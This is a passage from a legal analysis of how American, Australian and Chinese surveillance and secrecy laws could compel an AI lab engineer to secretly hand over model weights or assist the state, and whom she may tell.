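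Congress may make the question moot. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) described a plan to revive the programme through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes over. On 18 November, lawmakers had not decided whether to do so. If they do nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target once the March approval expires.

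### Orders that name a "specified person"

Those individual orders are FISA's original method, and they may be the American power that matters most to a compelled employee. The government must show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The surveillance court's order can then direct a carrier, landlord, custodian or "other specified person" to provide all information, facilities or technical assistance needed for the surveillance, again in a way that protects its secrecy. The person doesn't have to be a communications provider. If the court names the engineer, she must help, whereas a British warrant probably couldn't oblige her to.

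FISA has a parallel procedure for physical searches, and its definition of a search includes reproducing information. If the FBI suspected a researcher at the lab of working for a foreign intelligence service, the court could authorise a search of his workstation and order a system administrator to let agents copy the drive. If the researcher had stored weights there, the agents would leave with a copy of them, and the lab's management might not know.

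However, ODNI explains that such a search can cover only property that the foreign power or its agent owns, uses or possesses, or that is in transit to or from them. The FBI can't get an order to copy a lab's weights merely because another agency would find them useful. A broad reading of "uses" might cover the shared cluster on which the researcher trains models as well as his workstation, but the FBI would have to persuade a judge to accept that reading.

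The administrator's duty of secrecy is as vague as the one in a section 702 directive. FISA requires her to protect the secrecy of the search and to keep any records about it under government-approved security procedures, but it doesn't specify whom she may tell. If the suspect is a junior researcher, informing the head of security might not endanger the search and could even make it easier. In practice the agents would probably decide who else in the lab could know, and a cautious administrator would go along with them. The 2024 Act also made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to wilfully pass on an application for a surveillance order to an unauthorised person. The administrator would normally see only the order, so a charge of defying the court or leaking classified information is more likely.

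Until March 2020, the FBI had a broader power. It could ask the surveillance court to order the production of "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation, which arguably included a drive full of weights. ODNI reports that this power now applies only to investigations that began before 15 March 2020 or that concern earlier offences. In newer cases, the government can demand records only from businesses such as airlines, hotels, storage facilities and car-hire firms. The court issued three business-records orders in 2025.

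### Gag orders in criminal cases

Ordinary criminal investigators can also seek a gag when they demand customer data from a communication or remote computing service. Under 18 U.S.C. 2705(b), they can ask a court to forbid the provider to notify "any other person" of the warrant, subpoena or court order. The judge must grant the gag if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or tamper with evidence, intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise the investigation. The gag lasts as long as the court thinks appropriate. Since 2017, Justice Department policy has been that prosecutors should ask for a year or less in most cases.

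Such an order goes to the provider, so a lab that receives one knows about it. The order doesn't mention employees separately, and staff who discuss it to comply are hardly notifying another person. As in Britain, the lab is more exposed through its cloud company, because prosecutors can get an employee's messages from that company and have a court forbid it to tell the lab.

Congress has tried to restrain these gags, with little result. The NDO Fairness Act, which the House passed in 2023, would have limited how long they last, but it died in the Senate. In November 2025, Congress passed a spending law that let providers tell a senator's office about most demands for its data despite a court's gag. The House voted a week later to repeal that provision. Neither measure included a new right for employees to inform their employers.

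### The grand jury cannot silence its witnesses

A federal grand jury is a group of citizens who hear a prosecutor's evidence in secret and decide whether to charge someone with a crime. It can subpoena the engineer personally, make her testify under oath, and order her to bring documents or data. If she refuses without a valid legal excuse, such as the right not to incriminate herself, a judge can jail her for contempt. A prosecutor can use this power to make her explain how the lab trains its models, which a letter can't do.

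An employee who testifies before a federal grand jury may normally tell her employer everything. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lists the people who must keep grand jury matters secret, including the jurors, the court reporter and the government's lawyers. Witnesses are not on the list, and the rule forbids imposing secrecy on anyone who isn't. Prosecutors sometimes attach a letter asking the recipient not to discuss the subpoena, but the request is not binding. Signal, the messaging company, has publicly described what it handed over in response to a grand jury subpoena of October 2026.

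A grand jury subpoena can still come with a gag under section 2705(b) if it goes to a provider for customer data, and courts have occasionally silenced a witness when prosecutors showed a compelling need. Even where Rule 6(e) lets the engineer speak, she can't obstruct the investigation. If the lab's executives are the suspects and she warns them so that they can delete files, she commits a serious crime.

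The American power that can force an engineer to reveal her employer's secrets orally, the grand jury subpoena, generally leaves her free to tell her employer about it. This makes it a poor tool for a prosecutor who wants the secrets without the lab's knowledge. As soon as she told the lab, it could ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena.

### An engineer in a San Francisco lab

If two FBI agents stop the engineer on her way to work and hand her a document, the answers to the four questions depend on what kind of document it is.

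1. Whom can the state serve? A national security letter is really for the lab, even if it has her name on it. The government could address a section 702 directive, a FISA order or a grand jury subpoena to her alone. With none of them can it lawfully take the lab's weights just because it wants a copy. It would need a criminal investigation to which they were relevant, or a foreign agent who was using them.
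2. Who must stay silent? A letter with a valid gag binds her, the lab and everyone they tell. A directive or FISA order binds her to protect the secrecy of the operation, and the rules on classified information bind her as well. A subpoena normally binds neither her nor the lab.
3. Whom may she tell? With a letter, she may tell the lab's general counsel and anyone she needs in order to comply. With a subpoena, she may tell whomever she likes. With a directive or a FISA order, she should find a lawyer who can get clearance before she says anything to her manager, since neither document has to list anyone she may tell.
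4. How does the silence end, and what is the punishment for breaking it? The gag on a letter may end at one of the FBI's two reviews or in court, and breaking it with intent to obstruct can mean five years in prison. Secrecy under FISA has no such timetable. It can last for as long as the information stays classified, which may be decades after she has left the lab, and a wilful leak can bring ten years.

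## Australia: the dispute over whether an employee can be ordered alone

In Australia, lawyers and officials disagree about the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that the state can order an employee alone. Since December 2018, Australian agencies have been able to order a "designated communications provider" to give technical help in secret, and the law defines a provider as a "person" who does certain things. Critics warned that police could therefore order a single developer to work without her employer's knowledge. The government denies this. Some lesser-known powers let police and intelligence officers name an employee directly.

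### Requests, assistance notices and capability notices

Parliament created the disputed powers in the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018, which added Part 15 to the *Telecommunications Act 1997*. The outline of Part 15 describes three instruments (Federal Register of Legislation, 1997).

- A technical assistance request asks for voluntary help. It can come from the head of ASIO (the domestic security service), of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, or of the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence. Police chiefs and the heads of several crime and anti-corruption commissions can make one too.
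- A technical assistance notice, or assistance notice, compels a provider to help with abilities it already has. The head of ASIO can give one, and so can the police chiefs and commission heads, though state police need the federal police commissioner's approval.
- A technical capability notice can compel a provider to build a new ability. Only the attorney-general can give one, with the communications minister's agreement. The British instrument of the same name also needs approval from a Judicial Commissioner, but no judge approves the Australian one.

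Both kinds of notice must serve national security or help enforce laws against crimes that carry at least three years in prison. Whoever gives a notice must be satisfied that its demands are reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible.

Under section 317E, the help can include removing encryption that the provider applied, installing software, giving access to a device and "providing technical information". An agency might use that last item to make a lab explain how its model works, which a British equipment interference warrant doesn't seem to allow. But section 317ZH cancels any demand for something the agency would otherwise need a warrant to do, so police probably couldn't use a notice alone to obtain a lab's weights.

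No request or notice may make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology. An agency can ask for a weakness aimed at one person's account or device, unless it creates a material risk that an outsider could reach somebody else's secure information. A chatbot company might therefore have to open one suspect's account, but not build a way into every account. This rule does little to protect the company's own secrets, because an engineer who copies model weights with her usual login doesn't weaken any encryption.

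### An AI lab as a "designated communications provider"

A lab with a public chatbot is almost certainly a provider. Section 317C lists fifteen kinds of provider, and the fourth is a person who provides "an electronic service that has one or more end-users in Australia". An electronic service lets people access material over a telecommunications network, or delivers it to them that way. Websites count, and "material" includes text and data in any form. One user in Australia is enough, and the lab doesn't need an office there. A notice can require the lab to act abroad, though it has a defence if doing so would break the law of the country where it has to act.

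A notice must relate to the provider's "eligible activities", so a lab could argue that its chatbot makes it a provider only of the chatbot. That argument is weaker in Australia than in Britain, because Australia's sixth kind of provider is a person who develops software that an electronic service relies on or will probably rely on, and that development is an eligible activity. If a model counts as software, this covers training the model behind a chatbot, and also training its successor if the lab is likely to release it.

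### Who may talk about a notice

Section 317ZF makes it a crime to disclose information about a request or notice, punishable by up to five years in prison. In the March 2025 text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), the offence applies to officials, providers, providers' employees and contractors, and the contractors' employees. It still applies after they leave those roles. It covers information about voluntary requests, and even information that a notice does not exist, which creates a problem for warrant canaries.

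The main exceptions allow a person to disclose information:

- in connection with administering or carrying out Part 15;
- for legal proceedings, or to get legal advice about Part 15;
- to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security or the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversee the agencies;
- as statistics, limited to the total number of each instrument that a provider received over at least six months;
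- with written permission from whoever gave the notice, if the provider asks for it.

The list doesn't mention employers, but the first exception may cover them. The Department of Home Affairs takes that view in its guide for companies, *The Assistance and Access Act*, which says employees and employers may discuss a request or notice "as needed to provide the assistance". The statute may allow more, because "in connection with" is broader than "as needed". It plainly lets an engineer tell the head of security when she needs his approval to open a server. She also has a good argument that she may tell him so that the lab can ask the agency to withdraw the notice. Her argument is weaker if she only thinks he ought to know.

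The legal-advice exception doesn't require the employee to consult her own lawyer, so the lab's general counsel seems to qualify, as with an American national security letter. But if prosecutors charged her, she would have to point to some evidence that an exception applied.

An agency can ask a provider to help conceal a covert operation. Section 317E excludes false statements and dishonest conduct from that kind of help, so the agency cannot use it to make the engineer lie if her manager asks what she is doing. She could decline to answer, but a careful manager might notice that. It is less clear whether an agency could ask her to keep her work out of an access log, since a court might well call that dishonest.

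### Can police give a notice to one developer?

In 2018 critics of the new law, including Nate Cardozo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, said police could order individual developers to help without their company's knowledge. Developers feared they would have to secretly add malware or backdoors to their employers' products.

The Department of Home Affairs rejects this in its guide: "Assistance cannot be sought from individual employees". It says requests go to the corporate entity itself. The department was less categorical in an internal guide for police and intelligence agencies, which The Guardian obtained under freedom of information law. According to OzSpeedTest's *Employees not the target of encryption laws*, the department told agencies that notices "are not intended to be issued to persons within an organisation", although one could go to a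 sole trader. An intention is only a policy, which a later government could change, so the department needs a limit in the Act to justify "cannot".

The definition of a provider favours the critics. Section 317C restricts only two of its fifteen kinds of provider to corporations, so "person" keeps its usual wide meaning in the other thirteen. An engineer who writes code for a chatbot "develops" software for an electronic service, in the ordinary sense of the word. Section 317ZB also sets a much lower maximum penalty for providers that aren't companies, so Parliament must have expected some providers to be individuals or other unincorporated businesses. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia's security monitor recommends changes to controversial 'anti-encryption' legislation* (2020) puts the maximum for refusing a notice at roughly A$10 million for a corporation and A$50,000 for an individual,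 at 2020 values.

The rest of Part 15 supports the department's view, because its clauses treat the provider as the business and the employee as somebody who works for it. The secrecy offence lists providers and their employees separately. Section 317G protects a provider's "officer, employee or agent" from lawsuits over voluntary help the provider gives. A provider can also ask an agency to let "a specified employee" speak about a notice.

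They don't settle the matter, though. The secrecy offence would need to mention employees even if some of them were also providers, because it has to cover staff who develop nothing, such as accountants and receptionists. Parliament also excluded employees explicitly elsewhere. Its definition of a "contracted service provider" leaves out anyone who does the work as an employee, but section 317C has no such exclusion.

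A court would probably side with the department, because the critics' reading would make every programmer at a company a separate provider. But the engineer would have to decide whether to comply with a notice long before a court ruled. If she refused and the critics' reading was right, she could face the civil penalty.

The critics' reading would also make the secrecy rule harsher. When the department says that employers and employees can talk, it assumes that the employer has received the notice. If the engineer were the provider and could do the work alone, carrying it out would give her much less reason to tell her manager. The first two premises of the pessimistic argument would then be close to true.

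### Contractors have less protection

The department accepts that a sole trader can be a provider. Suppose the lab pays a self-employed developer to maintain its chatbot software, and she has the same access as an employee. An agency could give her an assistance notice in her own name and send nothing to the lab. She could tell the lab if doing so was connected with carrying out the notice, for example because she needed a password, but not just because she thought a client should know.

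The first premise is true for contractors like her even on the department's reading of the Act. A lab that wants to benefit from the department's assurance should therefore let employees, but not freelancers, access its weights. As in Britain, an agency could instead go to the lab's cloud company.

### What the Monitor recommended and what Parliament changed

In March 2019 the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security asked James Renwick to review the 2018 law. Renwick was then the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), an official who examines whether security laws are necessary and proportionate. In *A report concerning the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment (Assistance and Access) Act 2018*, completed in June 2020, Renwick found most of the law necessary. But his main recommendation was that a tribunal, rather than agency heads and the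 attorney-general, should approve compulsory notices. A retired judge with access to technical advice would help the tribunal.

According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's summary, Renwick's Recommendation 11 would exclude a provider's employees from the definition of a provider, so that an individual would count as one only if they were a sole trader. Renwick evidently wanted more than the department's assurance, but the recommendation doesn't prove that the critics were right, since lawmakers often amend a statute just to remove a doubt. The main text of the law firm's article says the change could remove the risk that an employee receives a notice personally, but a footnote assumes that only sole traders can receive one that way.

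The committee's own study, *Review of the amendments made by the Telecommunications and Other Legislation Amendment* (2021), considered complaints about the law's definitions. In March 2025, section 317C still referred to "a person" and had no exception for employees. Parliament had by then acted on a different recommendation, Renwick's proposal to give the powers to anti-corruption bodies. By July 2023, Part 15 covered the National Anti-Corruption Commission and several state equivalents, so more agencies could give notices, still without independent approval.

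A 2025 amending law doesn't seem to have changed this. PJCIS (2025), a statement from the same parliamentary committee, describes the law's five schedules, and none concerns who can receive a notice. A broader rewrite of surveillance law could settle the question, but Leeser, an opposition politician, complained in Parliament that the government had made almost no progress on one in nearly four years.

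The Federal Register of Legislation lists a newer version of the Act, dated 27 October 2026, so a lawyer advising an engineer today should check section 317C in that version. The lawyer should also check the secrecy offence, because of a government bill described in Australasian Lawyer's *Bill introduced to reduce over a third of Commonwealth secrecy provisions* (2026). The bill would repeal more than 300 secrecy provisions or remove their criminal penalties, and create a new offence for people with confidentiality obligations.

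In the early years, agencies seem to have preferred voluntary requests to compulsory notices. The government's annual report for 2019–20 recorded 11 voluntary requests from police and crime agencies and no compulsory notices. Those figures don't cover ASIO or the orders that agencies can obtain against named people, and they are too old to show what agencies do now.

### Orders that do name individuals

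Agencies have little need to win the argument over the word "person", because three other statutes let them compel an employee by name, using a document usually called an assistance order. This is easily confused with an assistance notice, but an order always accompanies a warrant or similar authority to search or access a computer.

All three statutes let an order name nearly the same people, including a suspect, the computer's owner, the owner's employees and contractors, anyone who has used the computer, and its current or former system administrators. The person must also know something useful about the computer or how its owner protects it. The order can require whatever information or help is reasonable and necessary to access the data, copy it or make it readable. An order could make an engineer give up a password or decrypt a drive of weights, but not explain a research discovery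 unless officers needed the explanation to read the files.

Under section 3LA of the Crimes Act 1914, a magistrate can order an individual engineer to help police who have a search warrant access computer data. Refusing can lead to up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the warrant concerns a serious offence. The section doesn't impose secrecy, so the engineer may normally tell the lab that employs her, as long as she doesn't help a suspect destroy evidence. The lab might hear from the police anyway. If officers search a researcher's flat and use his laptop to open files stored elsewhere, section 3LB requires them to notify the occupier of the other premises if practicable. But if the lab rents its servers, the occupier they must notify may be the cloud company.

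Section 64A of the Surveillance Devices Act 2004 is more dangerous for a lab. Under it, a judge or a member of a federal tribunal can order a person to help police with a computer access warrant, which lets them enter a computer covertly. Refusing carries up to ten years in prison. Section 45 of the same Act makes it a crime to reveal that the warrant exists, with a maximum sentence of two years, or ten if the disclosure endangers somebody or harms an investigation. The exceptions mostly serve official purposes, and none names the employer. The engineer could hardly mention her order without revealing the warrant.

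The third power belongs to ASIO. At its request, the attorney-general can order a named person to help with access to a computer, without involving a judge. Refusal carries up to five years in prison. The ASIO Act doesn't separately require secrecy about these orders, but the federal Criminal Code punishes people outside government who pass on certain official information, for instance if it is classified secret or the disclosure damages national security. An engineer who received such an order would be unwise to assume she could discuss it with her manager.

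ASIO can also ask an employee to help voluntarily. The 2018 law gives people who do so limited protection from civil liability, so her employer might be unable to sue her for helping. INSLM considered one aspect of this protection unnecessary.

Police need a warrant connected with a suspected crime before they can use an assistance order, so they can't use one just because the government wants a copy of a lab's model. ASIO's test is looser. It can get a warrant for a computer if access would substantially assist it in collecting intelligence on an important security matter. If ASIO believed that a lab's model was helping a foreign power to attack Australian networks, access to the weights might meet that test.

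### An engineer in a Sydney office

If the engineer works in a lab's Sydney office and two officers stop her in the car park with a document, the answers to the four questions depend on the document's title.

1. Whom can the state serve? It can give the lab any of the Part 15 instruments. It can name the engineer alone in an assistance order, if it has a warrant for a computer she knows. It can probably not give her an assistance notice while she is an employee, but it could if she were a freelancer.
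2. Who must stay silent? A Part 15 notice silences the lab and any staff and contractors who learn of it through their work. An order under section 64A effectively silences her and anyone she tells about the warrant. An order under section 3LA doesn't silence anybody by itself.
3. Whom may she tell? With a notice, she may tell managers and colleagues in connection with carrying it out, a lawyer (probably including the lab's general counsel), and the oversight bodies. With a section 3LA order, she may normally tell her employer. With a section 64A order, she should not tell her employer unless the officers confirm that the law allows it.
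4. How does the silence end, and what is the punishment for breaking it? Section 317ZF has no end date, and the maximum is five years in prison. The agency can permit disclosure of a notice, but only if the provider asks, so an employee can't apply for permission herself. Revealing a computer access warrant can bring two years, or ten if it harms an investigation.

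## China: a general duty to help and to keep the help secret

Chinese law obliges all citizens, including those no official has ever contacted, to help the intelligence services and keep their secrets. In Britain, the United States and Australia, an engineer normally has such duties only once officials hand her a document or tell her that one exists. A Chinese officer who asks for help doesn't have to do so in writing, so there may be no order for the lab to discover or a lawyer to check.

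### Article 7 and its translations

The duty comes mainly from the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017 and amended in April 2018. *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the law from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, still listed the 2018 text as the latest version in March 2026.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law" (依法). They must also keep any secrets of that work they learn. A provincial government has posted the Chinese text online as the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2020).

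Some translations garble the secrecy clause. In a machine translation of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), from the web page of the legislature, the National People's Congress, citizens must keep secrets "known to the public", which makes no sense. On openparliament.ca, which republishes Canadian parliamentary debates, a politician quotes the clause as a duty to "protect national intelligence". That wording suggests guarding files, but the clause requires people to keep quiet.

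Even good translations differ in ways that affect the engineer. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a study by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, quotes a version in which citizens must "keep secret the State intelligence work that they know". This omits the noun "secrets", which makes everything about the work secret. The Chinese text includes the noun, so an engineer could at least argue that an officer's phone call was not a secret. Carlsson's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a briefing for Sweden's national China centre, keeps the noun but omits "in accordance with the law", the phrase the law's defenders rely on most.

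### What an officer can ask for

Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. These agencies include the intelligence arms of the state security bodies, the police and the military. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "require". *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a paper published by Canada's intelligence service, translates it as "request". The difference matters little, because Article 7 already obliges citizens to help.

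Article 14 doesn't require a judge's approval, a written order, a deadline or notice to the employer. The state in China can therefore order an employee to help without ordering the company, which is the first premise of the pessimistic argument.

Under the more formal Article 16, officers who have approval and show their credentials may question individuals and may read or take files, materials and objects. They could use this power to obtain a drive of model weights or to make an engineer explain a discovery. Article 12 lets an agency set up a lasting "cooperative relationship" with a person, so the engineer's help could continue after handing over one file.

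The permitted purposes are broad too. Article 2 counts economic and social development among the interests that intelligence work protects. A Chinese officer could therefore use the statute's opening articles to justify taking a lab's weights merely because the country would benefit from having them. Officials in the other three countries would struggle to justify taking them on that basis.

The penalties in the intelligence law itself are light. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs intelligence work can receive a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or face prosecution if the conduct is also a crime. The article doesn't mention a simple refusal to help, though an officer might treat one as obstruction. Article 29 sets the same penalties for leaks, but only for leaks of state secrets related to intelligence work, while the secrecy duty in Article 7 covers secrets of intelligence work generally.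 The Criminal Law punishes serious leaks of state secrets with up to seven years in prison.

For both offences, the agency can instead recommend that the person's work unit discipline them. If that unit is the lab, the agency would have to tell it that something had happened. An agency that wanted to keep the matter secret from the lab would presumably avoid this route. It might also avoid detention, since managers tend to notice when an engineer is absent for two weeks.

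### The other security laws

Three more statutes repeat or extend these duties. The first is the National Security Law of 2015. In *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, Article 77 requires citizens and organisations to give necessary support and assistance to state security bodies, the police and the relevant military bodies, report clues about harm to national security, and keep state secrets. The duty to assist extends beyond intelligence work. ODNI's 2023 warning about US companies' local Chinese staff also covers this law, and adds that the investigations these staff assist may expose how the companies operate.

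Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) requires citizens and organisations to help with counter-espionage and to keep state secrets and the secrets of counter-espionage work. The translation renders "in accordance with the law" as "duly", so English readers could easily miss the reference to the law.

In a formal investigation under the counter-espionage law, at least two officers must gather the evidence, and they must show identification and the relevant legal documents, according to *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign businesses by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. To inspect files, they also need a notice that the head of a state security office at city level or above has approved and that the files' "holder or custodian" must sign. If the holder is the lab, somebody in authority there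 will probably see the notice. But the custodian could be the engineer, and an officer who only asks for her cooperation under Article 14 does not need a notice.

The revised State Secrets Law took effect in May 2024. Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that the authorities have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Article 13 includes secrets about activities that safeguard state security. An officer's request to the engineer could therefore be a state secret, but only if an authority has classified it, and she can't know whether that has happened unless someone tells her.

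The revision also added "work secrets". According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, Article 64 defines these as facts that government agencies and related entities produce or acquire in their work, which are not state secrets but could have adverse effects if leaked. *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), by the American law firm WilmerHale, warns that officials could interpret the term arbitrarily. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who founded a site that translates Chinese laws, told NBC Chicago that Article 64 was "the most problematic" in the revision because departments might apply the label overzealously.

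Geopolitechs replies that the concept has always applied mainly to government staff. Article 64 supports that view because it places the duty on agencies and related entities, not on citizens at large. The article is therefore a weak basis for silencing an engineer at a private lab. But it leaves detailed rules to separate regulations, and she will probably keep quiet if an officer tells her that their conversation is a work secret.

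### Employer, foreign parent, lawyer

None of the four statutes lists an employer, a foreign parent company or a lawyer as someone who may be told the secret. The intelligence law does let anyone complain to the authorities about an agency that exceeds its powers, and Article 27 forbids reprisals against people who do so. The National Security Law gives a similar right.

The Chinese statutes protect only secrets, so whether the engineer may tell her employer about a request depends on whether the request is a secret and, if it is, on who is allowed to know it. The statutes don't mention employers, but that doesn't prove she must stay silent. Employers' absence from the British list of exceptions matters because British law otherwise bans nearly all disclosure. The Chinese statutes have no such list.

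She can most easily justify telling a manager in the lab's Chinese subsidiary. If an officer asks for help openly and never mentions secrecy, she can argue that there is no secret to keep. The subsidiary is also an "organisation" with a duty to help, and she may need its permission to reach the files. If the officer has told her the request is classified, she would be wise to ask him whether she may tell her manager.

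Telling the foreign parent is much more dangerous, because the information would leave China. The Criminal Law separately punishes anyone who illegally supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to people or organisations abroad, and the sentence can be life in prison. According to Zhong Lun, "intelligence" covers matters of national security and interests that are not public or should not be, so the information needn't be a classified secret. In one case Zhong Lun describes, a seed-company manager sold rice seeds to a foreign spy agency. Secrecy officials classed the seeds as intelligence, and in January 2024 a court in Hefei sentenced him to 18 months. A message telling a parent company in California about a visit from state security would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" than rice seeds are.

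Chinese rules sometimes explicitly restrict disclosure to foreigners. For example, ODNI describes a 2021 rule that bars companies from sharing newly found software flaws overseas until the authorities have assessed them. No comparable rule covers requests for help from an intelligence agency. The engineer who wants to warn her parent company could therefore argue that she is allowed to, but she would risk years in prison if that argument failed.

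She faces less danger if she asks a lawyer what Article 7 requires without describing the request. But the statutes have no equivalent of the British and Australian exceptions for legal advice, so once she reveals details, she relies on the same argument about what counts as a secret. The lawyer owes the state the same duties she does. *Lawfare by proxy*, from Sinopsis, a project that studies Chinese influence, notes that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Communist Party risk disbarment and prison.

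The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that the order forbids the employee to tell the employer. This is unproven for telling a manager in Beijing, but close to true for telling the head of security in California, who is most likely to act on the information.

### Does the duty follow a citizen abroad?

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, had strong reasons to deny that the intelligence law applies abroad. It commissioned a 37-page opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun and, as the Financial Times reported, submitted it to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. The opinion, from May 2018, held that the law does not reach Huawei's staff and subsidiaries abroad. Sinopsis objects that one of its two authors was a member of the Communist Party and that the firm's managing partner was a party official. These ties are a good reason to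 check the opinion's reasoning, but they don't show that it is wrong.

The law firm Mannheimer Swartling took a wider view, concluding that the duty could bind Chinese citizens wherever they live, as well as the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It reasoned that Article 7 refers to citizens and organisations without a geographical limit, whereas the Cybersecurity Law expressly applies within Chinese territory, and that international law generally lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad. It also concluded that the duty covers a foreign company's subsidiary in China but not the parent company. Carlsson agreed with both conclusions in 2025.

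The wider view is plausible, but Mannheimer Swartling's study is not strong evidence for it. The study used an English translation and expressly did not interpret the statute under China's domestic legal system. International law would permit China to bind its citizens abroad, but that doesn't show that China has done so. Article 10 supports the wider view a little because it authorises intelligence work outside the country, but it is addressed to the intelligence agencies. Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, avoided the question. He accepted that citizens and organisations must assist intelligence work, and added that China asks its companies to "strictly abide by local laws" abroad.

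The dispute matters less than it seems for the engineer who flies home to see her parents. She is in China when the officers speak to her, so Article 7 applies to her then on either view. It is harder to say what they can do if she returns to her lab and ignores them. Carlsson says the state may be able to pressure people abroad through family or property in China, which makes citizenship less important in practice. Even giving up a Chinese passport may not end China's claim on a person. Carlsson cites Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who, according to the Chinese authorities, has taken back his Chinese citizenship. A lab that worried only about staff with Chinese passports would therefore misjudge the risk and treat many loyal employees unfairly.

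### How much "in accordance with the law" limits

Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, has argued that Western critics often misunderstand Article 7. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) presents this as part of an effort to defend the law in foreign media. Still, the law's text offers a serious argument for Gu's view. If citizens must help only "in accordance with the law", Article 7 may not itself authorise demands for help, and an officer would have to find authority for each one elsewhere. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids agencies to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets.

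Article 14 of the same statute lets an officer ask for whatever help is necessary. Article 19 prohibits an agency from leaking a lab's trade secrets, but not from collecting them.

Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, makes a more basic objection to the Zhong Lun opinion. In a reply quoted in *Huawei*, an online article about the company, he says that China "does not recognize any limits to government power". In his view, the authorities can put pressure on a company or person in many ways besides prosecution. The FCC (2020) took a similar position when it designated Huawei a security threat, citing both the laws that oblige companies to cooperate and the government's "general non-adherence to the law". An engineer who thinks a demand is unlawful has no usable court challenge, so she can do little except refuse and complain to the authorities.

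If Clarke is right, the wording of Article 7 matters less than both its critics and its defenders suppose. The Canadian paper observes that the 2017 law officially approved things the services had long done, including compelling citizens to cooperate. An article on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, likewise found that earlier statutes contained many of the law's powers. Carlsson concludes that the law made no practical difference to Chinese citizens, because their difficulty in refusing comes from the power of the party-state. On this view, repealing Article 7 would hardly improve a Chinese employee's position.

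### The Zoom employee

The best-known American case of an employee in this position is that of Xinjiang Jin, who worked in China for Zoom, the American video-calling company. The US Justice Department unsealed a criminal complaint against him in December 2020. Jin was Zoom's main contact for Chinese police and intelligence officials. Prosecutors alleged that he gave those officials information about users and helped shut down at least four online meetings commemorating the Tiananmen Square massacre in May and June 2020. To justify the closures, he and others allegedly used fake accounts to make it look as if the organisers supported terrorism or shared child abuse images.

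Zoom knew that Jin dealt with the authorities, because that was his job. China had blocked Zoom's service in September 2019, and the company had agreed to appoint a contact for official requests to get it restored. In June 2020 Zoom publicly admitted closing accounts after complaints from the Chinese government. But Zoom said it learned only from a later investigation that Jin had tried to get round its access controls and had shared some users' data with officials. Zoom dismissed him.

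In April 2023 prosecutors widened the case to ten defendants, including Chinese police officers. Jin was still at large, and American courts do not normally try someone who has never appeared before them, so the allegations have not been tested at trial.

The case shows that a parent company may learn little even when it knows which employee deals with the state and roughly what the state wants. It is weaker evidence about secret compulsion, because prosecutors charged Jin as a willing conspirator and the charges don't depend on whether Article 7 or any other law obliged him to help.

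### What AI companies say about Chinese law

American AI companies have cited legal compulsion mostly as a reason to distrust Chinese competitors and customers. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House's science office that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, to manipulate its models to cause harm. OpenAI also said that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to comply with demands for user data.

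In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it doesn't serve, such as China. Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that they would find this hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer.

Both companies compete with Chinese labs, and neither statement cites a case of officials using the intelligence law against an AI company. Their general concern still fits the text of Article 7. The same concern applies to an American lab's subsidiary in Beijing, because the article covers companies in China whoever owns them.

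### An engineer in a Beijing office

Suppose the engineer is a Chinese citizen who works for the Beijing subsidiary of an American lab, and a state security officer invites her to tea.

1. Whom can the state serve? It doesn't have to serve anybody. The officer can ask her for help directly, and he can separately ask the subsidiary. The American parent is outside the law's reach. If she were a foreign citizen, Article 7 would probably not bind her personally, but officers could still question her under Article 16, which refers to "individuals".
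2. Who must stay silent? She must keep any secrets of intelligence work that she learns, and so must any colleague or manager she tells. Whether the invitation to tea is such a secret is unclear unless the officer says so.
3. Whom may she tell? She may complain to the authorities if the officer exceeds his powers. No text expressly allows or forbids her to tell her manager or a lawyer. Telling the American parent could expose her to a charge of supplying secrets or intelligence abroad.
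4. How does the silence end, and what is the punishment for breaking it? The intelligence law sets no end date. A state secret normally stays secret for up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on its level. A minor leak can bring a warning or 15 days' detention, a serious one up to seven years in prison, and supplying secrets abroad can bring a life sentence.

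## Company rules that require staff to report government demands

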